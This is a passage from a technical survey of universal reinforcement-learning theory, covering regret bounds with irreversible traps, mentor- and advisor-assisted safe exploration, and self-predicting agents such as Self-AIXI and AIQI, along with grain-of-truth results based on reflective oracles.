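| 10 bits | 10 | 24,000 | 1.0 million |
| 20 bits | 20 | 24 million | 1.0 billion |
| 30 bits | 30 | 25 billion | 1.1 trillion |

Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of errors, as it doubles the factor 1/w in Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies. This growth is unavoidable for deterministic environments too, because any agent in OnlyOne may have to try nearly all N actions.

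Structure in the class of environments can lower the bound on errors. In a Markov decision process, one observation about a state rules out many environments. For processes with a given number of states, specialized algorithms make a number of errors that grows at most quadratically with the number of states. Applying MERL to a list that approximates all such processes gives a bound that grows exponentially. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether some version of MERL performs as well as the specialized algorithms.

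These error counts also don't measure how much reward an agent loses in a trap. In HeavenHell, both hypotheses predict the same reward for the optimistic agent, so it acts on whichever comes first on its list. If that hypothesis is false, the agent loses a reward of 1 at every step but makes only one error. The theorem's bound for these two environments is 46 errors at the settings in the table.

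Counting errors can even favour an agent that enters a trap. Suppose an agent would need to make 1,000 errors to learn its task, but a door leads to a room with no reward and no exit. An agent that walks through the door at once makes only one error ever. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that in some classes the algorithm with the fewest errors would behave this way. They attribute this to the measure, and note that MERL itself does not seek out traps. An agent in an environment that is not recoverable can therefore make few errors and still lose almost all the available reward.

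### One safe answer

A mentor can remove this difficulty in HeavenHell. The agent asks for help before its first action, and a mentor who knows which action is safe takes action 0 in μ₀ or action 1 in μ₁. The agent then collects all m rewards and has no regret, whereas without a mentor no policy can guarantee an expected regret below m/2. The mentor needs to know only which action is safe, a single bit of information, but this information is useless to the agent after the first action.

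If the agent had to ask at every step, the mentor would be making all the decisions, so useful results bound the number of questions as well as the regret.

### An advisor who avoids traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can delegate any action to an advisor, who then acts in its place while the agent watches. The agent has a list of N hypotheses, each describing a Markov decision process with finitely many states and how the advisor would behave in it.

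The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-term value, and in every state it must take a long-term optimal action with probability above some ε. It may otherwise act poorly. In a bandit problem, where no pull does lasting damage, even an advisor who picks levers at random meets both conditions.

The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current belief, as in Thompson sampling, and follows an optimal policy for it over a fixed interval. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent permanently drops hypotheses whose probability has become very low.

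In HeavenHell, the agent might first draw μ₀, which calls for action 0. Under μ₁ the advisor would never take action 0, so the agent delegates. If the advisor then takes action 0, the agent can rule out μ₁ and never has to delegate again.

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy from the starting state, so falling into a trap counts in full. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

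C · [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) ]^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4)

Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and t measures how large a loss a recoverable error can cause. The theorem requires a discount factor γ close enough to 1. With high probability, the number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4) if the other quantities stay fixed.

If the time scale of the discounting, 1/(1−γ), increases from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations grows by a factor of ten. Since the time scale grows by a factor of 10,000, the agent delegates a much smaller share of its actions. It has to know the discount factor in advance, because the length of its intervals depends on that factor.

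A longer list of hypotheses again weakens the bound. With 2^20 hypotheses, the factor of N^(3/2) alone is about a billion. Even with C and all the other factors set to 1, the bound on regret falls below 0.01 only when the time scale exceeds 10^44 steps. The advisor solves the problem of traps, but the time needed to reach a given bound still grows exponentially with K(μ).

### Assuming the worst

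Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the restriction to finitely many states and hypotheses. Their agent has a prior over a countable class of environments, which may contain all computable ones, and another over a class of possible mentor policies. These classes must contain the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and rewards in the true environment must stay above some positive minimum.

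At each step, the agent collects the most probable environments until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest value in the worst of these environments. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, it randomly draws an environment and a mentor policy according to its beliefs. If the mentor policy's value in that environment exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's chosen policy by more than a random margin, the mentor takes the next action. The mentor also acts if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

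In HeavenHell, with equal weights and β = 0.95, the agent considers both environments. Each first action leads to zero reward in one of them, so the agent asks for help. If it gave one environment a weight of 0.97, it would ignore the other and might act without asking, so safety depends on a sufficiently high β.

As the agent ages, its value becomes at least as high as the value of following the mentor from the same history, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

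Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either the reward or the questions. They say that they know of no finite-time bounds for general environments except those on predictions about the agent's own policy. But they do prove a quantitative safety result that covers the agent's entire life. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as an explosion, provided that a program within the class's limits on computing time and memory can recognize it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

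1 − (1−β) / (c · w(μ))

The proof uses an environment μ′ that behaves like μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant c is the ratio of the prior weights of μ′ and μ. Until E happens, both environments predict the same percepts, so observations cannot change this ratio. If β is high enough, μ′ always remains among the environments that the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks.

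Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI did not try a better lever because it falsely believed it was in an environment of this kind. Here the same kind of false belief protects the agent from events that its designers could not specify, and the mentor shows it which departures are worthwhile.

The protection requires extreme pessimism. If μ′ has a prior weight of 2^(−30), the risk stays below 1% only if 1−β is below about 10^(−11). Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a much higher weight on μ. A more complex environment would then require more of the mentor's time instead of causing more mistakes by the agent.

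### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the Bayesian belief with an assumption about similarity. The agent sees an input at each of T steps and chooses an action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities for the actions it chooses. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the answers of a mentor it can ask for help. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps minus the agent's.

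A mentor alone is not enough. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half of the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess has an average risk of 0.000025, the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would certainly survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps at which an agent asks goes to zero, the worst-case regret of any such agent approaches 1 as T grows.

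The positive result adds two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to be learned in settings where mistakes are harmless. Second, taking the mentor's action for one input on a different input must add risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. The agent does not need to know L.

The agent follows a standard learning algorithm, which favours policies that have disagreed with the mentor least often. It asks the mentor for help at random, and also whenever the current input is too far from any input for which the mentor took the proposed action. With a one-dimensional input and a million steps, it asks at random 10% of the time and treats a distance of more than 0.0001 as too far. If we leave out constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.0001 · L, so the total risk is at most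 about 0.01 · L.

For inputs with n dimensions, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. This model does not include reward. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also collect high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it can, even with infinitely many states. They compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start in the same state and then act separately. An agent that enters hell while the mentor goes to heaven therefore has the full regret of m.

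Their proof builds on the earlier algorithm and divides the regret into a part due to the states the agent reaches and a part due to the actions it takes there. The regret over T steps is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the share of steps at which the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero. The mentor has to demonstrate an action whenever asked, but need not be optimal. If the mentor is poor, a guarantee of matching its reward is weak, whereas Kosoy's agent can become optimal with a poor but safe advisor.

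All these rates depend strongly on the number of dimensions. The table omits constants and logarithms, and its columns on risk and questions refer to the 2024 result.

| Dimensions | Steps T | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question | Average reward lost per step (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one million | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 |
| 1 | one trillion | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.001 |
| 10 | one million | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 |
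| 10 | one trillion | 0.27 | 52% | 0.28 |

With ten dimensions, the bounds do not guarantee much independence from the mentor even after a trillion steps.

### Doing nothing instead of asking

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can abstain for a guaranteed reward of 0. If it acts, its reward is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. They assume that similar inputs give similar rewards and that acting is beneficial for one known, familiar input. Because the inputs do not depend on the agent's choices, the agent never enters a trap, and the irreparable harm in this model is an unlimited loss in a single step.

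An agent that always acts in the first round, as many bandit algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But a cautious agent can also do badly if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs in a run of T steps are at distance T from the familiar one. Acting may then give a reward of 1 every time, or it may give a loss proportional to T. An agent that never acts has a regret of T in the first case, and an agent that acts even once has about as much regret in the second. As in HeavenHell, the agent cannot find out which case it is in without risking the loss.

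If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut obtain sublinear regret against the better choice at each step. Their agent experiments only within a distance of the familiar input, and this distance grows with T. The rate again gets much worse with more dimensions. HeavenHell has no safe way to abstain, so this method would not help there.

### Whether the assumptions remove the difficulty

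In HeavenHell, a mentor tells the agent which first action is safe. A list of N candidates also provides most of the answer, since the agent then has only about log₂ N bits left to learn. One could therefore object that the assumptions of these theorems remove the problem.

Kosoy replies that no agent can overcome traps without prior knowledge, as the HeavenHell example proves. She adds that this knowledge already exists for any task a person can do, and that a human advisor can pass on knowledge too intuitive to write as a formula. Plaut and colleagues argue that the usual assumption that mistakes are recoverable is also strong, and that for a surgical robot it is less plausible than assuming a surgeon is present.

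The reply is convincing on two points. Every regret bound needs some assumption about traps, and a mentor does not make the problem trivial. An agent that always asks has no regret against its mentor, so the hard part is to keep regret low while asking rarely, and the 2024 impossibility result shows that this requires further assumptions. In Kosoy's setting, even an agent that always delegates can fail, because the advisor may be safe but earn little reward.

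None of the bounds with a rate covers all computable environments. Each requires a finite list of environments, a close approximation to one, or inputs for which similar cases have similar consequences. The pessimistic agent comes closest to AIXI's generality, but its guarantees for reward and questions have no rate.

Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognize a dangerous plan even if they would never have carried it out themselves. A mentor who only watches and intervenes could therefore let the agent carry out such a plan, while one who demonstrates actions only needs to behave safely. Demonstrations help less when the agent reaches situations that are also new to the mentor.

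## Agents that predict their own actions

When a mentor takes the first action in HeavenHell, the agent learns which environment it is in. If the agent chooses the same action itself, it learns nothing from the choice, because it chose without knowing the environment.

AIXI accounts for this difference by treating its actions as inputs. Each environment in its class assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions, but not to the actions themselves. AIXI's choices therefore change the weights of the environments only through the percepts that follow. The drawback is that AIXI does not predict its own behaviour and has to search through every possible sequence of actions and percepts to plan. Several newer agents predict their own actions instead.

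### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the danger with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows which box contains the prize always opens that one. A model built from records of the expert correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

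Now suppose an agent that doesn't know where the prize is uses this model to choose a box. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the agent picks one at random. If it then updates on its choice as it would on an observation, it becomes certain that this box holds the prize, because in the model only someone who knew the prize was there would have opened it. The true chance is still 1/2, and the agent would have become just as certain about the other box if it had picked that one.

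Let θ be the hidden arrangement, a the action and o the observation. After watching the expert, the correct belief is proportional to

P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

After the agent's own action, it is proportional to

P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula omits the probability of the action, because the agent's choice did not depend on θ. Statisticians call such an action an intervention. Ortega and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning normally gets this right automatically, because it treats an action as a label that selects a probability distribution over percepts. AIXI also treats actions this way.

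The extra factor can outweigh the evidence from rewards. In another of their examples, one of five levers gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each of the others does so with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The table shows an agent's belief that lever 3 is the best, before and after it pulls lever 3 for the first time.

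| | Own pull counted as evidence | Own pull treated as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the reward | 60% | 20% |
| After a reward of 1 | 82% | 43% |
| After a reward of 0 | 33% | 8% |

An agent that counts its own pulls as evidence becomes more confident in a lever by pulling it, even when the lever gives nothing. Ortega and colleagues compare such agents with agents that treat their pulls as inputs, a method that amounts to Thompson sampling. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three agents that counted their pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever, and one of them pulled it 19 times for five rewards. All three agents that treated their pulls as inputs chose the best lever in at least four of the last five rounds.

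### Self-AIXI

An agent can safely predict its own actions if it keeps what it learns about itself separate from what it learns about the environment. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define such an agent, Self-AIXI. It has the mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture, ζ (zeta), over policies that might describe its own behaviour. Its actions update only the policy weights, and the percepts that follow update only the environment weights.

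Self-AIXI rates each action by the reward it expects if it takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts, and it picks the action with the highest rating. AIXI instead assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. Under Self-AIXI's beliefs, its choice is at least as good as the behaviour that ζ predicted. Self-AIXI then updates ζ on this choice, so the next prediction includes the improvement.

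However, a wrong self-prediction can persist because the agent acts on it. For example, an agent might play rounds of two steps, knowing the rules and counting only the current round's rewards. If it presses a blue button first, it earns 0.4 for the round. If it presses a red button first, it earns 1 if it presses red again and nothing otherwise. If ζ gives a probability of 0.3 that the agent would press red again, the agent values the first red press at 0.3 and presses blue. After a first red press, it would in fact press red again, because red would then earn 1 and blue nothing. But it never reaches that point, so ζ never improves. The agent earns 0.4 per round, while a Bayes-optimal agent with the same knowledge earns 1.

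Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value under ξ and the best possible value under ξ goes to zero. The proof assumes that, on average, this gap after the worst possible next action stays below 1/γ times the gap after the agent's own action, where γ is the discount factor. For a discount factor of 0.99, this means the gap can be at most about 1% larger after the worst action. They conjecture that the assumption holds except in unusual classes.

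Even with the assumption, the result compares Self-AIXI with AIXI, not with the informed agent. If AIXI would stop exploring too early, Self-AIXI may do so too. Catt and colleagues chose this target because AIXI does not meet the stricter standards and agents that do meet them tend to destroy themselves. In their experiments, a small approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

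### AIQI

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) go further and remove the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), directly predicts how much reward it will collect after each possible action. "Q" is the usual symbol for the value of taking a given action and then following a given policy.

AIQI predicts the return, the discounted sum of the next H rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The return horizon H is long enough that later rewards hardly matter. AIQI rounds each return down to a multiple of 1/M, so it has only M possible values to predict. With M = 10, for example, a return of 0.57 becomes 0.5.

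The agent learns from past returns, but can calculate each one only after H steps. It inserts past returns into its history at intervals of N steps, counting back from the present, where N is at least H. With H = 3 and N = 5, an agent at step 21 inserts the returns of steps 16, 11, 6 and 1. The return of step 16 covers the rewards of steps 16 to 18, which the agent has already received. At step 22, it inserts the returns of steps 17, 12, 7 and 2. AIQI thus needs N predictors, each used at every N-th step. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture over rules that assign a probability to every possible return, given the current action and the history with its inserted returns.

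At each step, AIQI calculates the expected return of every action and takes the action with the highest. With a small probability τ, it picks an action at random instead.

In the two-arm problem with a discount factor of 0.9 and a lever B that gives 1, an AIQI agent that usually pulls A will sometimes pull B at random. A single pull of B followed by pulls of A returns about 0.04 more than pulling A throughout, because the first step carries a tenth of the total weight and B gives 0.4 more than A. If M is at least 25, these returns always differ after rounding. AIQI can therefore learn that B is better without representing how the levers work. Once it pulls B more often, the returns it observes rise further.

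### Why AIQI's exploration is enough

Kim and Lee assume that each predictor gives positive weight to the true distribution of AIQI's returns. Dominance then holds, and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem implies that the forecasts become accurate on the agent's own history.

The proof then extends this accuracy to other actions. AIQI takes every action with a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions. With two actions and τ = 0.01, this is 0.005, so the agent follows any given two-step plan with a probability of at least 1 in 40,000. The forecasting error after those two actions is therefore at most 40,000 times the average error over everything the agent might do in those steps. This factor is constant for plans of a fixed length, so the errors for all such plans also go to zero.

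Once the forecasts are accurate, AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest value, assuming that it continues with its own policy. This is only one-step optimality, but it now holds at every position the agent could reach within the next L steps, where L = N − H + 1. The gap between the agent's value and the best available value at a history h then satisfies

gap(h) ≤ one-step gap(h) + γ · expected gap(next history)

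Here the next history follows the action for which the two values differ most. Applying the inequality L times leaves a sum of small one-step gaps and a remainder of at most γ^L. The interval N therefore has to be longer than the return horizon H. The difference between N and H gives the proof future steps over which it can still use the same inserted returns.

AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. With probability 1, the gap between its value and the best value available from its own history eventually stays below any given number greater than ε. The designer can make ε as small as desired, but not zero, because AIQI never stops taking some random actions. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, τ must be at most 0.001, M at least 1,000, H 66 and N at least 104.

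Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI's value under ξ eventually comes within ε of the best value under ξ. AIXI would then expect to gain at most about ε by taking over. The proof for Self-AIXI relies on an assumption about untaken actions that Kim and Lee call unjustified. Their argument shows that Self-AIXI becomes asymptotically ε-optimal without this assumption if it acts at random with probability τ. In the button example, such an agent sometimes presses red first by chance. It then usually presses red again, which corrects its self-model.

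As with the strongly optimal agents described earlier, constant exploration will eventually destroy AIQI if a short fatal sequence of actions remains available to it.

### Learning from someone else's history

AIQI's returns depend on what the agent does after the current action. If another policy produced the history, AIQI learns how well that policy performs, which may be a poor guide to what AIQI could achieve.

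Kim and Lee construct an environment with episodes of H steps. Taking action 1 at every step earns a reward of 1 at the end of the episode. Starting with action 1 but switching later earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns a smaller reward δ. In the recorded history, the other policy keeps taking action 1 to the end in only a fraction δ/2 of the episodes that it starts with action 1. If δ is 0.3, AIQI learns that starting with action 1 earns 0.15 on average and starting with another action earns 0.3. It therefore starts with another action and earns about 0.3 per episode, although it could earn 1.

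AIQI is therefore not always self-optimizing in the sense of Hutter's discounted theorem, which also covers agents that take over from another policy. AIXI is, because it can use a model of the environment to work out what a different policy would earn. In this example the class contains only one environment, so AIXI would take action 1 from the start. AIQI makes a mistake similar to that of the agent with the two boxes, since it treats someone else's behaviour as its own.

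### Experiments with AIQI

Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI. Both used context tree weighting, a fast method for averaging over many models that predict the next bit from the most recent bits. The AIXI approximation predicted percepts and planned by simulating possible futures, whereas the AIQI version predicted returns and did not plan.

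The tests were a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent has to find a goal, a simplified poker game with three cards, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it. Over eight runs of each, AIQI collected more reward than the AIXI approximation in the same computing time. This comparison favours an agent that decides quickly, and AIQI ran for 100,000 steps while the AIXI approximation ran for 10,000. Kim and Lee note that the approximation can play optimally if it gets far more computing time.

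The experiments do not test the theorem, because their settings fall outside its conditions. With N = H, there are none of the extra steps that the proof requires. M was 9 in two experiments and 13 in the third, but the theorem requires at least 1,000 when ε is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

### The grain of truth

The assumption that AIQI's predictors give positive weight to its true returns is hard to satisfy because those returns depend on AIQI's policy, which in turn depends on the predictors. Self-AIXI has the same difficulty, because its class of policies must contain Self-AIXI itself. Adding the agent to the class changes the mixture and therefore the agent, so the class may still not contain the new agent.

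Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition, called a grain of truth, into game theory in 1993. Each player predicts the others while they predict that player, and each player's prior must give positive weight to how the others actually play. The class of all computable strategies does not suffice for agents like AIXI, because the best response to a belief over that class is generally not computable and so lies outside it. A tiny class can easily satisfy the condition. For example, each player could consider only the strategies in one Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own strategy, but then the players would have nothing to learn.

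Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, make a much larger class possible. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with probability above p?" The program may itself call the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

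The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some queries at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle gave it with certainty. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2, and if it answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with exactly that probability. The oracle also determines how to assign the probability that is missing when programs never finish.

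*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, applies this idea to agents like AIXI. Its class of environments contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute. Leike shows that the Bayes-optimal agent for this class is also computable with the oracle, so the class includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. The same method works for AIQI if its mixtures cover all return-predictors that programs with the oracle can approximate to any accuracy. AIQI must then choose at random between actions of equal value, because the oracle may answer at random in exactly those cases.

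Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They write that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they give a solution. They also use the oracle to construct a Self-AIXI with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate these agents ever more closely.

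### One belief over actions and percepts

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, which rules out some hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world might do better to assume that the same laws produce its actions and its percepts. The most direct way to express this assumption is to use Solomonoff's universal distribution for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

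Joint AIXI's hypotheses gain weight if they predicted the agent's own actions well, even if they predict the percepts no better than others. This misled the agent with the two boxes, and it can also interfere with learning a very simple rule. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. For any sequence of actions, AIXI's mixture gives the correct rewards a probability of at least the prior weight of this environment. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards goes to zero.

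Dominance would prevent this if one of the hypotheses correctly described both the rewards and the actions. But the sequences in the proof are not computable, so no hypothesis can generate them with certainty. The result concerns the worst case. The theory does not rule out a harmful sequence, because Joint AIXI's actions are not drawn from its own belief, but Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce one.

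Part of the trouble is that the forecast probabilities can add up to less than 1. If one rescales them at every step so that they add up to 1, the belief eventually predicts the next percept correctly in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the agent does. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for random environments. Reflective oracles avoid the problem in another way, by making the agent's own behaviour part of the class of hypotheses.

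### Environments with other learners

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single belief over actions and percepts, and they want an agent's own actions to count as evidence. They replace environments with universes, which describe both the agent and its surroundings. A simplicity prior over universes favours those that contain similar agents. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two copies of it takes roughly 1,000 fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents of that size, so its prior weight is about 2^1000 times as large.

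Predicting its own actions can change what an agent chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, let both players earn 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other nothing. For an agent that treats its action as an input, its belief about the other player doesn't depend on that action, so it expects to earn 0.3 more by defecting, whatever the belief is. Now suppose an agent that predicts its own actions faces a similar player and expects it to make the same choice with probability p. The expected reward is 0.7p for cooperating and 0.3p + (1−p) for defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above about 0.71.

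This differs from the delusion about the boxes. There, the action was linked to the prize only because the expert knew where the prize was, so the link disappeared when an ignorant agent chose. Two copies of one program will make the same choice in the same situation even if neither knows anything about the other's choice. Whether such a link should guide a decision is disputed. Meulemans and colleagues follow evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the action matter, so an agent should defect even against an exact copy.

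Given a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues' agents converge to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its beliefs about the universe. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, as with the two-arm agent that never tries lever B.

Agents that explore can reach an equilibrium that does not depend on false beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who use Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even in unknown games, and Kim and Lee derive the same result for players who use AIQI. But these results again take the players' history as given. Suppose an opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. AIQI will eventually defect by chance, and from then on defecting is the best response. The players are in equilibrium, but the agent earns 0.3 per step and can never return to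 the 0.7 it earned from cooperation.

### Whether self-prediction gives a rate

For prediction, it does. If Self-AIXI's classes contain the true environment μ and its own policy π, dominance holds for actions and percepts together. The total expected divergence of its forecasts along its own history is then at most

ln(1/w(μ)) + ln(1/ω(π))

where ω(π) is the prior weight of its policy. For two weights of 2^(−100), the limit is about 139. With reflective oracles, a limit of this kind applies even if the environment contains other learners. The agent pays once for not knowing the world and once for not knowing itself.

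None of these papers proves a rate for reward. Kim and Lee's theorem holds only in the limit of infinite time because it relies on the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. Replacing that step with the logarithmic bound on forecasting errors would bound the expected number of steps at which AIQI falls short by more than ε. This bound would depend only logarithmically on the prior weight, but exponentially on the number of actions and the horizon. With two actions and the settings given earlier for an ε of 0.1, the proof needs forecasts that are accurate to within about 5 × 10^(−130). For prior weights of 2^(−100), the bound would be more than 10^263 steps.

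Like the error counts in the previous section, this count would not limit regret in environments with traps.
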